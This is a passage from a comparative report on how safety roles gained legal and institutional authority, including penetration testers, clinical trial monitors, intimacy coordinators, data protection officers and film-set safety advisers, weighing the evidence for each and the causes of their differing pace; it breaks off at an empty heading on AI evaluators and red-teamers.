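At times, British law has instead created uncertainty for penetration testers. Buckley's article reported worries that an amendment to the Computer Misuse Act might threaten commercial testing. In 2006 Parliament made it an offence to supply hacking tools in the belief that someone would probably use them for a crime. Testers and criminals use many of the same tools, so whether supplying one is an offence depends on what the supplier believed. Prosecutors have not used the offence to shut down commercial testing. But a quarter of a century after the act passed, one provider in the Lancaster study still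 thought there was too little guidance on where it applied.

The CyberUp campaign, backed by several security companies including NCC Group, wants Parliament to add a defence for people who act in good faith to prevent crime or protect a system. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended a public interest defence in a 2023 review of technology regulation. The main argument against it is that an intruder could claim afterwards to have been doing research, and police would have to disprove it. Supporters answer that courts already weigh claims about motive in other offences, and that a defence could require researchers to promptly report what they find and take no more data than they need.

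Governments consulted on the act in 2021 and 2023 but did not change this part of it. In December 2025, 35 years after the act created the offence, well-meaning researchers in Britain still had no statutory defence. That month the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

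## How much evidence of effectiveness each role had when it gained authority

Before each of the three roles became compulsory, there was good evidence of the danger that prompted it, but much less evidence that the role would reduce that danger. Inspecting a few dozen investigators is enough to show that many keep bad records. Showing that monitors improve those records requires comparing similar investigators who get more and less monitoring, and the first large trials of this kind appeared more than half a century after American law required monitoring.

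### What people knew when the rules came in

The argument for FDA's 1963 rule was the thalidomide disaster. The closest thing to an early evaluation of monitoring was the inspection survey of 1972 to 1974, which found that most investigators had broken the rules. But the survey had no comparison group of unmonitored investigators, so it can't show whether monitoring had failed or had kept compliance from being worse.

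The tiger teams' unbroken run of successes didn't prove that testing reduced real break-ins, though it looked like stronger evidence. CHECK, which existed to help departments choose a firm, didn't prove this either. Its examination measured whether a tester could break into a practice system, which is useful to know but gives little idea of how secure the client will be a year later.

HBO had the least evidence, because it made coordinators compulsory in the same year that they first worked on screen productions. Supporters of the role relied on testimony, some of it very persuasive. Elle McAlpine, an actor who became a coordinator, told Berridge and Horeck that she had to ask for the make-up artist to come into the room during a sex scene because the crew was so heavily male. Such accounts show how performers come to harm, but not how often it happens or how much a coordinator would help.

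In developing a way of working, Lizzy Talbot drew on weak evidence from a question put to a Facebook group in 2016. Talbot gave the figure of nine in ten bad experiences from memory five years later, and Berridge and Horeck don't give the number of replies. The poll could measure only the problem, not whether coordinators helped, because it asked about scenes that actors had mostly played without one. Using it to develop a method was still reasonable, since it only had to show that bad experiences were common enough to be worth somebody's time, and discussing a scene in advance takes little effort to try. The poll would be much weaker support for a rule binding a whole industry.

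### More monitoring against less

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a cheaper or easier option is at most slightly worse than another, whereas an ordinary trial tests whether one treatment is better. The researchers decide in advance how much worse they would accept, which they call the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with their data. The option passes if even the unfavourable end of that range is inside the margin. An option that fails may still be just as good, because a small trial gives a wide range.

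ADAMON, a German study, was believed by its researchers to be the first fully published trial to compare the effectiveness of monitoring strategies. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, 2017). Under extensive monitoring, monitors compared every patient's data with the hospital's files. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that patients existed and had consented, then checked key data for only a fifth to a half of them, depending on the site. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as long on site.

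Independent auditors, who did not know which regime a site had followed, checked the files of 1,618 patients for uncorrected major violations in consent, eligibility, treatment, the measurement of results, or the reporting of serious side effects. They found at least one in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under the risk-adapted regime. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found almost no difference. Their margin would have allowed a rise from 7% of patients to 12%, and the result fell well inside it. They calculated that extensive monitoring could have cut the rate of violations by at most 8.2 percentage points.

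The researchers had expected violations in 5% to 10% of patients. The actual rate ranged from 18% in one trial to 99% in another, regardless of the monitoring method. Some violations were serious, such as giving cancer patients the wrong dose, but others were minor. Of the 292 problems with consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no positive evidence that anyone had unknowingly joined a trial. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed trial protocols so complicated that doctors were bound to break them, a problem that monitoring could not fix.

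ADAMON's result would be the same whether the two monitoring regimes were equally good or equally useless. Drug researchers deal with this problem by comparing a new drug with an old one that has already beaten a placebo. Full monitoring has not been shown to beat no monitoring, and a drug trial's sponsor can't lawfully leave half its sites unmonitored to find out. By requiring monitoring before anyone had tested it, regulators made the most informative test very difficult to run.

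ADAMON contains some evidence that monitors are useful. They reported 432 problems with consent, 69% of which had been resolved by the time of the audit. When a site mishandled a report of a serious side effect, extensive monitoring made it more likely that the report was late rather than missing. If doctors learned from monitors' visits, one would also expect fewer violations among later patients at a site, but there was no consistent fall. Monitors seem to have been better at repairing mistakes than at preventing them, and a wrong dose is much harder to repair than a missing date. In some trials, the people who received monitors' reports reacted so weakly that systematic problems continued. The disappointing result may therefore partly reflect monitors' lack of influence rather than a failure to notice problems.

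The French OPTIMON study is less favourable to cheaper monitoring. It covered 22 studies, including 15 randomised trials, and assigned 83 sites to full checking or a risk-based plan. Klatte's 2022 thesis, *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, reports that 40% of participants in the risk-based group still had a major violation after monitoring, against 34% under full checking. The researchers had decided to accept a difference of up to 11% but could not rule out one of 22%, so the risk-based plan failed the test. OPTIMON was small, with 759 participants in the final analysis, and had not appeared as a full journal article when the thesis was written.

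In OPTIMON's risk-based group, staff checked the one-page consent forms remotely, and consent violations were rarer than under full checking (7% against 10%). Violations of the entry criteria were twice as common (12% against 6%), probably because confirming eligibility usually means reading much of the medical record, and remote checks worked less well for that.

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (Klatte et al., 2021), a Cochrane systematic review, found only eight suitable studies. Combining ADAMON and OPTIMON gave a risk ratio of 1.03 (range 0.81 to 1.33), so uncorrected major violations were about as common under risk-based monitoring as under the approach it was compared with. The reviewers had moderate confidence that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. That conclusion is generous, since the range includes a third more violations, and Klatte concedes that formally demonstrating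 non-inferiority would take more studies.

### Fewer visits, or none

START, an international trial of when to begin treating HIV, came closest to testing what monitoring visits add. It included 4,371 adults at 196 sites in 34 countries. Every site checked its own files twice a year, and a statistical centre watched the incoming data. Monitors also visited a random half of the sites each year. Major violations were found for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

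START had no independent auditors like ADAMON's, so visited sites may have recorded violations for more participants only because someone was there to look. The other sites may have had similar violations that nobody recorded. The extra findings also mattered little. The most common consent violation was a missing signature page, and visitors found no forged data and no participant who had joined without proper consent. Klatte reports that the visits cost $2,035,392, which is very roughly $40,000 for each additional participant with a recorded violation.

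The cost per finding looks much lower when researchers count every kind of finding. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) reviewed 43 academic studies that followed ADAMON's principles and reported a cost of $166 per finding. Findings about patient safety were rare in these studies too.

If most visits find little, sponsors could visit only the sites that show warning signs, such as late forms or unusually few reports of side effects. British academic trials were already doing this when *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) formally evaluated it for the first time. In the study, TEMPER, monitors visited 42 pairs of sites in three large cancer trials. One site in each pair had shown warning signs, and the other was similar in size and experience but had shown few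 or none. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the sites with warning signs and 81.0% of the others, so by this measure the signs did little to identify the sites with serious problems.

Many of the problems concerned re-consent, when patients have to sign again because the known side effects have changed slightly. Leaving those findings out, as an independent committee had recommended before the first analysis, widened the gap, with serious problems at 85.7% of the sites with warnings and 59.5% of the sites that had looked fine. On this measure, warnings helped identify the worse sites but still missed many serious problems. A smaller study in another large trial had more encouraging results, with serious findings at 11 of the 12 sites picked out by a statistical check and at two of nine comparison sites.

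*Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, by Cragg and colleagues, re-examined the TEMPER findings and, according to Klatte, suggested that feasible central processes could in theory have detected or prevented 98% of them. The share could be lower in practice, because recognising a known error is much easier than spotting it in advance. Evidence that central checks work in practice is growing. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, accepts that central statistical monitoring improves several indicators of data quality. However, the largest body of data comes from interested parties. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, by de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), examined 1,111 sites in 159 trials, and most of the team work for CluePoints, which runs the monitoring platform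 they studied.

### How much full checking changes

Monitors spend an estimated 46% of their time on site comparing hospital files with the trial's database, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024). This changes very little of the data. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. Hospitals corrected 3.7% of the data for any reason after first entering it. In the median study, monitors' checks against hospital files led to corrections to only 1.1% of the data.

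The team worked for large drug companies, which stood to save money on monitoring, and for Medidata, the software firm that supplied the records. They also could not separate crucial data from trivial. In a trial with a million entries, 1.1% is 11,000 corrections, and a few of them might concern deaths or doses. But independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. Tudur Smith and colleagues, whose work Sheetz and colleagues summarise, compared one trial's data before and after full checking. Most errors were random copying mistakes, and correcting the errors left the main conclusions unchanged but affected one secondary analysis. Full checking also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

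Partial checking doesn't always save money. Klatte describes a French comparison of 126 patients in six studies, in which checking only the key items left 0.78% of those items wrong. Partial checking saved €5,841 in monitors' time but gave data managers so many extra queries that the total cost rose by €3,081.

Hamidi and colleagues are more cautious about cutting back on source checking. They reviewed 28 articles on its quality, and none reported what share of the real errors a checker catches. They find it ironic that a trial must keep calibration records for its devices when nobody has to calibrate the person comparing the files. Without that figure, a sponsor can't know how many errors it will miss if it halves its checking or how many it misses when it checks everything, which undermines the case for full checking too.

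### What would count as evidence for penetration testing

A bank can estimate how thorough penetration testers are by giving the same system to two who work independently. Suppose one finds 20 weaknesses and the other 15, with ten on both lists. The second tester has found half of the first tester's weaknesses, so has perhaps found half of all the weaknesses, which would make the total 30. Together the testers have found 25, leaving about five for an attacker. This method underestimates the number left, because some weaknesses are easy for every tester to spot and others are hard for every tester. If the two lists barely overlapped, a clean report from one tester would be very weak evidence that a system is secure.

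Knowles and colleagues interviewed people in the British trade about their practices and opinions, but did not test the testers in this way. The interviews suggest that agreement would be poor. They found confusion about Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security. The three accreditation bodies that ran the scheme had each adapted it to their own business, and people in the trade were unsure when it required a vulnerability scan. If organisations can earn the same certificate through different checks, the certificate is a poor guide to what was tested.

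It is harder to establish whether tested organisations suffer fewer breaches. Organisations that buy tests tend to be larger, spend more on security and attract more attackers. They are also better at noticing break-ins, so they may report more breaches than untested organisations even if they suffer fewer. A government could address this by offering tests to councils in a random order over several years and comparing those already tested with those still waiting. It would have to count repaired weaknesses as well as breaches, because testing helps only if councils fix the problems it finds.

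Testers have one advantage over the other two roles. A tester who gets into the payroll system has shown that it can be done, and the client can repeat the attack to confirm it. Many of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed liked tests for this reason and wanted auditors to use them as evidence of how well a company's security measures work. But one person close to the writing of standards asked, "Why is penetration testing better than auditing security records?" The answer depends on which method finds more weaknesses for the same money, and the market survey had no figures for that.

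### What would count as evidence for intimacy coordination

Academic writing on intimacy coordination is still sparse. According to Berridge and Horeck, much of it is by people trained in the practice and focuses on theatre and teaching. Their interviews and Sørensen's explain how coordinators work and why producers hire them, but interviews with practitioners can't show whether performers now come to less harm. Berridge and Horeck also noticed how much their interviewees enjoyed describing creative solutions and projects that succeeded against the odds. Most people like to talk about their successes at work, which is a reason to interview performers as well.

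Surveying actors would be fairly easy. If half of actors without an intimacy coordinator felt pressured in their last intimate scene and 35% of actors with one did, a survey would need only about 170 actors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Finding a fair comparison would be harder. Attitudes changed after #MeToo whether or not a production had a coordinator, and the directors who welcome coordinators were probably more considerate already. Some coordinators told Berridge and Horeck that they knew of good practice from before their job existed, though it depended on the director. Comparing the same director's productions before and after HBO's rule would help account for differences between directors, but not for the change in attitudes.

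### Authority without proof

Scandal, fear of liability and buyers' needs did more than evidence of effectiveness to give all three roles authority. Frauds also strengthened trial monitoring after it was already compulsory. In the early 1990s it emerged that a surgeon in Montreal had falsified records so that ineligible women could join American breast cancer trials, and the National Institutes of Health responded by tightening its monitoring requirements. Reanalysis without the surgeon's patients supported the same main conclusions. Stenning and colleagues cite high-profile frauds and international guidance as reasons site visits became standard, at least in industry trials.

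Evidence against a practice has been nearly as slow to take effect. By the time FDA endorsed risk-based monitoring in 2013, many researchers already doubted the value of checking all source data. Yet Hamidi and colleagues cite figures showing that, before the covid-19 pandemic, industry adoption was only about 20% for reduced source checking and 16% for central monitoring. Academic researchers, who have less money and no drug approval at stake, moved faster. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) surveyed British academic trials units and found that 36 of the 37 that answered used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement site visits, although evidence-based guidelines on how to monitor were still lacking.

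It can be sensible to require a safety role before trials have shown that it works, because serious harm is usually rare and studying rare events takes very large samples. If something serious went wrong on one production in a hundred and coordinators halved that rate, a researcher would need about 4,700 productions with a coordinator and as many without to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Nobody could have gathered that many when HBO made its rule. Weaker evidence can be enough if the role is cheap, the harm is grave and the mechanism is plausible, as it is for all three roles. But the case weakens as the cost rises, and full source checking became one of the most expensive parts of a drug trial without anyone having to show that it worked.

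### Deterrence and records

Supporters of these roles can also object that the studies measure the wrong thing, because they can miss problems the roles prevent. If a council's technicians repair their servers every spring because the annual test is coming, the tester will find little, and a study that counts findings will make the test look like a waste of money. Similarly, a director who has to agree a scene in advance may never suggest something a coordinator would have opposed, and an investigator who expects a monitor may decide not to invent a patient.

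ADAMON could not have detected this deterrent effect. Every site had a monitor, and staff knew that auditors would come at the end, so any deterrent worked equally on both groups. The trial suggests that deterrence has little effect on ordinary carelessness, since the auditors found major violations in 62% of patients anyway. Deterrence might work better on deliberate fraud, because a forger has more to fear from a visit than a doctor who forgets a blood test does, but fraud is too rare for trials of this size to show whether it does. Even if the deterrent is real, it justifies some checking, not necessarily checking everything. Statistical comparison of sites may deter forgers more than visits do, since it is better at detecting invented data.

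These roles also leave records, such as a monitor's report, a tester's list of excluded systems or a performer's signed rider, which later show who knew what and who decided. The records may prove useful only in an inspection or a lawsuit, years after any study of the role has ended. But a record can also protect the organisation that commissioned it, as can having a coordinator on the payroll. Monitors' visits have other benefits that audits don't count, including, according to Cragg and colleagues, rapport with hospital staff and the training that monitors give.

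The deterrence argument needs evidence too, because people can make it for any inspection, even a useless one. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of a trial's sites to expect an audit and then auditing all of them.

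## How long each step took, and what explains the differences

Proof of effectiveness had little effect on when any of the three roles became compulsory, so something else must explain the large differences in speed. Intimacy coordinators for screen productions got their own union contract just over seven years after the first requirement to use them. Penetration testers worked for about three decades before any rule required ordinary businesses to commission a test.

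### The dates side by side

Each interval in the table starts at the occupation's first use requirement, which has a fairly firm date in all three cases. "Before" means the milestone came before that requirement.

| Milestone | Intimacy coordinators | Clinical monitors | Penetration testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practitioner | 2006 in theatre (12 years before); 2018 on screen | No date on record | Early 1970s (about 32 years before) |
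| First use requirement | October 2018 | 1963 | 2004 |
| First written standard | January 2020 (15 months) | January 1988 (25 years) | 1983, for computer products only (21 years before) |
| First accreditation or certification | April 2021, by the union (30 months) | Early 1990s (nearly 30 years) | 1999 (5 years before) |
| First binding contract or law | Late 2023 (about 5 years) | 1963 (the same rule) | 2004 (the same rule) |
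| First licence | None | None | April 2022, in Singapore (18 years) |

The coordinators' own union agreement, announced in December 2025, came seven years and two months after HBO's rule. Some of the earlier dates in their column make SAG-AFTRA look faster than it was. It announced accreditation in April 2021 but planned to post its registry only in spring 2022, about three and a half years after HBO's rule, and it states that a listing implies no endorsement. Private training bodies had been certifying coordinators since 2018, so a producer who wanted some kind of certificate never had to wait long.

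The table leaves out the nine and a half years between FDA's proposal of September 1977 and its final rule of March 1987. The 1963 duty applied throughout, so those years don't measure how long monitors took to gain recognition.

Only the testers roughly followed Wilensky's order, with legal backing near the end, and they were also the slowest. In the other two occupations the requirement came first and the written standard followed, by 15 months in one case and 25 years in the other. A requirement evidently doesn't force anyone to write a standard soon. The actors' union had members on set who needed to know what a coordinator would do, whereas FDA could leave the details to sponsors and blame them if things went wrong.

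### Where the clock starts

The coordinators' progress looks much slower when measured from Tonia Sina's work on staging intimacy in 2006. HBO's rule then comes after 12 years, the written standard after 14, accreditation after 15, the contract clause after 17 and the coordinators' own agreement after 19. Nearly two thirds of those 19 years passed before any screen company required the role.

Both starting dates are defensible. Counting from 2006 shows how long it took for a working method to get a powerful customer, while counting from 2018 shows how quickly the occupation progressed after that. If a first practitioner is somebody an organisation engaged to do the job, 2018 is the right date for film and television. The 2006 date also depends partly on hindsight, because people looked for the occupation's origins after it had succeeded. If it had failed, few would now remember what Sina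 wrote.

The choice of starting point also matters for penetration testers, and it changes the ranking. Intimacy coordinators got a binding rule 17 years after the first person known to have practised the method, while penetration testers took about 32 years. Both took about five years if we count from when a large institution first backed the role, which was HBO in 2018 for coordinators and the British government, through its CHECK scheme, in 1999 for testers. Most of the difference therefore comes from the years before a large institution backed the role.

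### Data protection officers

A data protection officer, either employed by a company or working under contract to it, checks that the company handles personal data lawfully. The role is a useful test because German law created it directly. The Federal Data Protection Act of 27 January 1977 required companies to appoint an officer in writing if they regularly had at least five employees processing personal data automatically, or twenty processing it by other means. Companies that processed data commercially for others had to appoint one whatever their size. The official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), sets a fine of up to 50,000 marks for failing to appoint an officer. The duty began on 1 July 1977, six months before most of the act took effect, presumably so that officers would be in place by then.

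The act gave these officers a stronger position than most safety roles start with. They reported directly to the head of the company and took no instructions on how to apply their expertise, and the company could not penalise them for doing their job. The act also listed their tasks, including keeping an overview of the data, supervising the software that processed it and training staff, so it set a rough process standard along with the use requirement.

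Riccardi (1983), in *The German Federal Data Protection Act of 1977*, traces the act to a general worry, growing through the 1960s, about what computers could do with personal records. No scandal explains the timing. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, called for regulation in March 1969, but as late as 1971 the government's official position was that existing laws were enough. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (Bundestag, 1973), is dated 21 September 1973, and parliament took another three years and four months to pass it. Companies had to have officers eight years and three months after the Bundestag's 1969 resolution.

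Riccardi calls the officer's position "equivocal" because the officer is an employee who must side with data protection against the employer if the two conflict. Officers could ask the state supervisory authority for help, but it had no enforcement powers over the company. If the company did nothing, the authority could only advise the affected person to go to court.

Companies appointed data protection officers long before they listened to them. In *What will mandatory DPOs look like under the GDPR*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the lawyer Axel Freiherr von dem Bussche says companies at first "took anyone who was close enough to the door of the board", and everyone laughed at the people they chose. He said this changed with Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, which began in 2013, 36 years after companies were first required to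 appoint officers. That is one lawyer's impression, but the head of the German officers' association also told IAPP that some companies still didn't appoint an officer when they should. Von dem Bussche said some businesses outsourced the job to people who earned an extra €150 a month for doing nothing.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended the role to every member state on 25 May 2018, almost 41 years after the German duty began. It requires a data protection officer mainly where a company's core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data about them. The required qualifications are still loosely defined. According to Thomas Helbing's *Designation of the Data Protection Officer*, a German lawyer's guide, officers need expert knowledge but do not have to fit a rigid profile. External officers may need a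 licence under the German law on legal services, but that law regulates legal advice in general and does not recognise data protection as an occupation.

The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, and German law is stricter, allowing dismissal only for a compelling reason, as Mondaq's *ECJ Strengthens Position of Data Protection Officers* explains. It took a long lawsuit to settle the limits of that protection. The semiconductor company X-FAB Dresden had an officer who also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In December 2017 the company removed him from the officer's post at the request of the state of Thuringia's data protection regulator, according to JD Supra's *CJEU Rules on Dismissal of DPOs*. Two German courts sided with the officer, and the Federal Labour Court then referred the case to the EU's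 Court of Justice.

The CJEU decided *X-FAB Dresden* on 9 February 2023. It held that a data protection officer can have a conflict of interest if their other duties involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. The court left national judges to assess each case on its facts, and allowed stricter national rules on dismissing officers as long as they don't undermine the GDPR's aims. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the chair of a works council normally cannot also be the data protection officer. The dispute had lasted five and a half years, and the resulting test applies to a role German companies had been filling since 1977.

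A government can also take legal authority away. de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection blog, describes an Interior Ministry draft dated 27 November 2026 that would abolish Germany's additional duty to appoint a data protection officer from 1 January 2028, leaving only the GDPR's narrower one. The change is in Article 4 of a bill on administrative procedure, and the ministry's announcement of the bill doesn't mention it. Companies would keep all their other data protection duties but often have nobody responsible for carrying them out. Officers whom companies had to appoint only because of the German duty would also lose their special protection against dismissal. The ministry presents the change as a cut in bureaucracy. Parliament hasn't voted on it, but the German duty had already been narrowed by raising the threshold for automated processing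 from five people to twenty.

### Film-set safety advisers

California's safety adviser is a good comparison for the intimacy coordinator because the industry, the studios and several of the unions are the same. In October 2021 the cinematographer Halyna Hutchins died on the New Mexico set of *Rust* when a gun held by the actor Alec Baldwin fired a live round. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on set safety just under 21 months later, on 10 July 2023. The part requiring safety advisers took effect about two years after that, on 1 July 2025.

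Safety supervisors were already working in Britain and Australia when a committee of the American directors' union recommended copying the role in 2021, according to DGA's *The California State Safety on Production Pilot Program* (2023). The union then lobbied for several years alongside the actors, the film crews and the Teamsters. State senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, said the agreement spread practices "already in use among Hollywood's top studios", according to his office's statement, *Legislature Passes Senator Cortese's Film Safety Bill Spurred by 'Rust' Movie Tragedy*. If so, the law mainly affected productions that had not yet adopted those practices.

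Section 9151 of the California Labor Code defines the adviser as independent of performers and crew, and bars them from holding any other job on the production. Candidates need two years of safety work in entertainment, 500 days in another crew position with suitable expertise, or five years of safety work elsewhere, plus two training courses. The adviser reports to the unit production manager but may, as a last resort, temporarily halt production while the people in charge examine a hazard. Of the five roles considered here, only this one has a legal power to stop the work, but the production's own decision-makers determine what happens after the pause.

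Under section 9152 of the same code, the adviser writes a risk assessment before filming and may inspect all locations, equipment and props, but may not touch a firearm. Performers, crew and union representatives can ask to see the assessments. The adviser must send a final report to a joint committee of unions and employers and to the California Film Commission within 60 days of the end of filming. A clinical monitor's report, by contrast, goes to the sponsor, and trial participants have no right to read it.

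The scheme is also the most fragile of the five. It covers only productions that take the state's film tax credit, which the directors' union puts at dozens a year. It ends in June 2030, and the section of law behind it expires on 1 January 2031 unless the legislature acts. An outside organisation must evaluate the pilot by June 2029, but its recommendations will not be binding. The studios have promised further pilots in New York and Georgia, covering at least one long drama per studio in each state.

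### Does law come last?

In three of the five occupations, law came at or near the beginning. FDA required sponsors to monitor their trials before there was any certificate for monitors, the German parliament created data protection officers by statute, and California set the safety adviser's qualifications in the same law that created the duty to hire one. These cases seem to clearly contradict the view that legal recognition comes late.

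This failure is only partial, because two kinds of law are involved. The laws Wilensky tracked mostly protected practitioners, for example by reserving the title of registered nurse. A profession has to organise before it can lobby for that protection, so such laws tend to come late. A law that requires clients to use a practitioner doesn't need an organised profession behind it. Licences have indeed come late or not at all in the five occupations. Only penetration testers need one specifically for their work, and only in a few countries. Singapore's requirement came about half a century after the first tiger teams.

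When the law comes before the occupation, qualified people don't exist yet. Germany gave companies five months to appoint someone and set no fixed qualification, and many appointed whoever was available. The actors' union and the studios asked only for "best efforts" to find an intimacy coordinator. California imposed a strict duty but delayed it by two years, which the directors' union justified by the time needed to find and train advisers. California's approach seems the best of the three for quality, at least on paper, but it left productions without the protection during the delay, and people can formally meet a training requirement without becoming competent.

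### Eight possible causes

Five cases are enough to check whether each suggested cause was present where an occupation advanced. A "yes" in the table means the cause was present, but it may not have contributed to the advance.

| Possible cause | Intimacy coordinators | Clinical monitors | Penetration testers | Data protection officers | Safety advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scandal just before the first rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
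| One dominant buyer | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Organised group of protected people | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Duty on the client | Yes | Yes | Since 2004 | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby occupation to copy | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Legal risk to the worker | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disputes over scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment by the party being checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

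Scandal is the factor most obviously connected with speed. HBO adopted its rule a year after the Weinstein allegations, FDA issued its 1963 rules about two years after the discovery about thalidomide, and California passed its law less than two years after the *Rust* shooting. Without a comparable shock, the German act took eight years from the first resolution, and a general duty to test computer networks took decades. But a scandal doesn't determine what kind of rule follows, or whether one follows at all. After the *Rust* shooting, attempts to ban ammunition on sets or to write safety rules failed several times before unions and studios agreed on amendments to a narrower bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *After 'Rust' shooting, California moves closer to impose film set safety rules* (2023) reported. FDA's scandalous inspection results in the 1970s brought money and inspectors within months,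 but the detailed rules on monitors stalled. An occupation can also gain authority without a scandal, as the officers and testers did, but it takes longer.

Having a dominant buyer explains less of the difference in timing than the British testing scheme suggests. The government was a large customer for tests, but it could not make its own departments use CHECK firms, let alone anyone else. HBO could set requirements only for its own productions. The most influential institutions were often not buyers but gatekeepers, which controlled something the client needed, such as approval to sell a drug, permission to take card payments, or a tax credit. The FDA never hired a monitor, and the card companies seldom bought the tests they required. In Germany no institution had this kind of control, so the state relied on an ordinary fine. Companies at first tended to appoint anybody at all, which suggests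 that the fine did not worry them much.

Organisation among the people being protected mattered most after the first rule. A leading actor's request, made without the union's involvement, led to the first intimacy coordinator on an HBO set. The union then turned a company policy into contract terms and later won access to riders and to the scenes themselves. In California, the unions got crews the right to see the risk assessments. Trial participants are scattered and often ill, and people whose records sit on a council's server don't know one another. Both groups still got protection through regulators or purchasers, so organisation isn't necessary for protection, but it does seem to affect whether protected people can see or influence what the specialist does.

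A requirement that clients use the occupation is the only cause that fits both the outcomes and the timing in all five cases. Penetration testers had skills, examinations and accredited firms before 2004, but no large private market until the card companies made businesses commission tests. Singapore's licence for sellers had no comparable effect. The fit is partly an artefact, though, because a use requirement was one of the milestones used to decide that these occupations had succeeded. Such a requirement reliably leads to hiring, but it doesn't ensure good work. German companies met theirs by appointing unsuitable officers, and some shops met theirs by buying cheap scans.

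The stunt coordinator was an obvious model for the intimacy coordinator, and supporters constantly compared the two. Sørensen cites research that treats stunt work as a way to prevent injuries and so avoid cost and delay, which is almost exactly the argument the union later made to producers for intimacy coordination. But the model doesn't explain the timing, because stunt coordinators had worked on film sets for decades before 2018 without anyone concluding that intimate scenes needed a coordinator too. Similarly, Britain and Australia had advisers for years before California did. A model makes a role easier to describe and defend once somebody wants it. Monitors and testers had no close equivalent, and the officers had only a loose one. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970 and had a public commissioner, but the commissioner was an outside regulator rather than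 an employee.

Only penetration testers face legal risk for their work, since they can go to prison for doing it without valid permission. But their slow progress began before American and British law made hacking a specific crime, in 1986 and 1990. By then, official testing had been going on for about 15 years without spreading far. The criminal law may even have helped larger firms while taking work from small ones. One case is not enough to tell whether the risk hurt testers more than it helped them.

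Disputes over scope occurred everywhere and delayed exact rules much more than first rules. The FDA's 1963 duty to monitor was vague enough to pass easily, but the proposal to specify checks against patients' records met resistance. Californian legislators made progress once they dropped a ban on guns on sets and required the adviser only on productions with a tax credit. Vague or narrow rules pass faster, but they leave the occupation arguing later about what the client must actually do. Buyers and sellers of penetration tests still disagreed about what a test was a decade after the card companies began to require one.

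All five roles are paid by the party they check, so that can't explain the differences in speed. It may have helped all of them start, because a producer, sponsor or company accepts a specialist more readily if it chooses and pays that person. German companies liked the officer partly because appointing one spared them regular filings with the authorities. The roles differ in how much the rules protect them from whoever pays them. Officers can't lawfully be dismissed for doing their job, and safety advisers file a report outside the production. Coordinators and monitors have much less protection, and they tend to depend on whether the client fears a union or an inspector.

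### Deadlines

The bargaining calendar is missing from the list of causes, and it may explain the later intervals better than several that are on it. The actors' contracts with the studios come up for renewal every three years, in 2020, 2023 and 2026. The union published its standards in January 2020, only months before that year's contract, which contained new rules on nudity but no duty to hire a coordinator. The 2023 contract added the "best efforts" clause, and the 2026 contract extended it to background actors. So the five years from HBO's rule to a binding clause may be due as much to the calendar as to resistance from producers. If the renewals had fallen in 2021 and 2024, the interval might have been three years or six.

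California's advisers started on 1 July 2025 partly because the new round of tax credits began that day. Lawmakers had to settle the credit's terms anyway, and they dealt with set safety at the same time. FDA had no comparable deadline, and nothing lapsed while its 1977 proposal on monitors stayed unfinished. Recurring negotiations can also help opponents, because each renewal is a chance to weaken a clause. The safety adviser provision has an expiry date, so its supporters must persuade lawmakers again by the end of 2030.

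### How far five cases can go

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight possible causes, especially when several causes occurred together. Intimacy coordinators, for example, had a scandal, a willing broadcaster, a union and a model to copy within about two years, and comparing these occupations can't show how much each contributed. The claims about gatekeepers and deadlines both came from these same cases, so testing them requires other cases.

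All five also succeeded to some degree. The two additions show that law need not come last, but they were obvious candidates because law created them, so they can't show how often a legislature that wants a new safety role gets one. A better test would list scandals, say every fatal accident or abuse case that led to a public inquiry in a few industries over thirty years, and count how many produced a compulsory role within five years. If most did not, scandal would look like a much weaker cause than it does in the table above.

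The dates are less certain than they look in a table. IAPP dates the German duty to appoint an officer to 2001, 24 years after the statute that contains it, probably because of a later revision of the law. The 1999 date for CHECK comes mainly from one of its founding members. An error of a year or two would matter little for the testers, whose intervals run to decades, but a great deal for the coordinators, whose whole on-screen history spans eight years. The dates also don't show how widely each requirement applied. The German duty covered companies across the economy in 1977, while California's covers a few dozen productions a year, yet each counts as one first use requirement.

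## Where AI evaluators and red-teamers stand in 2026

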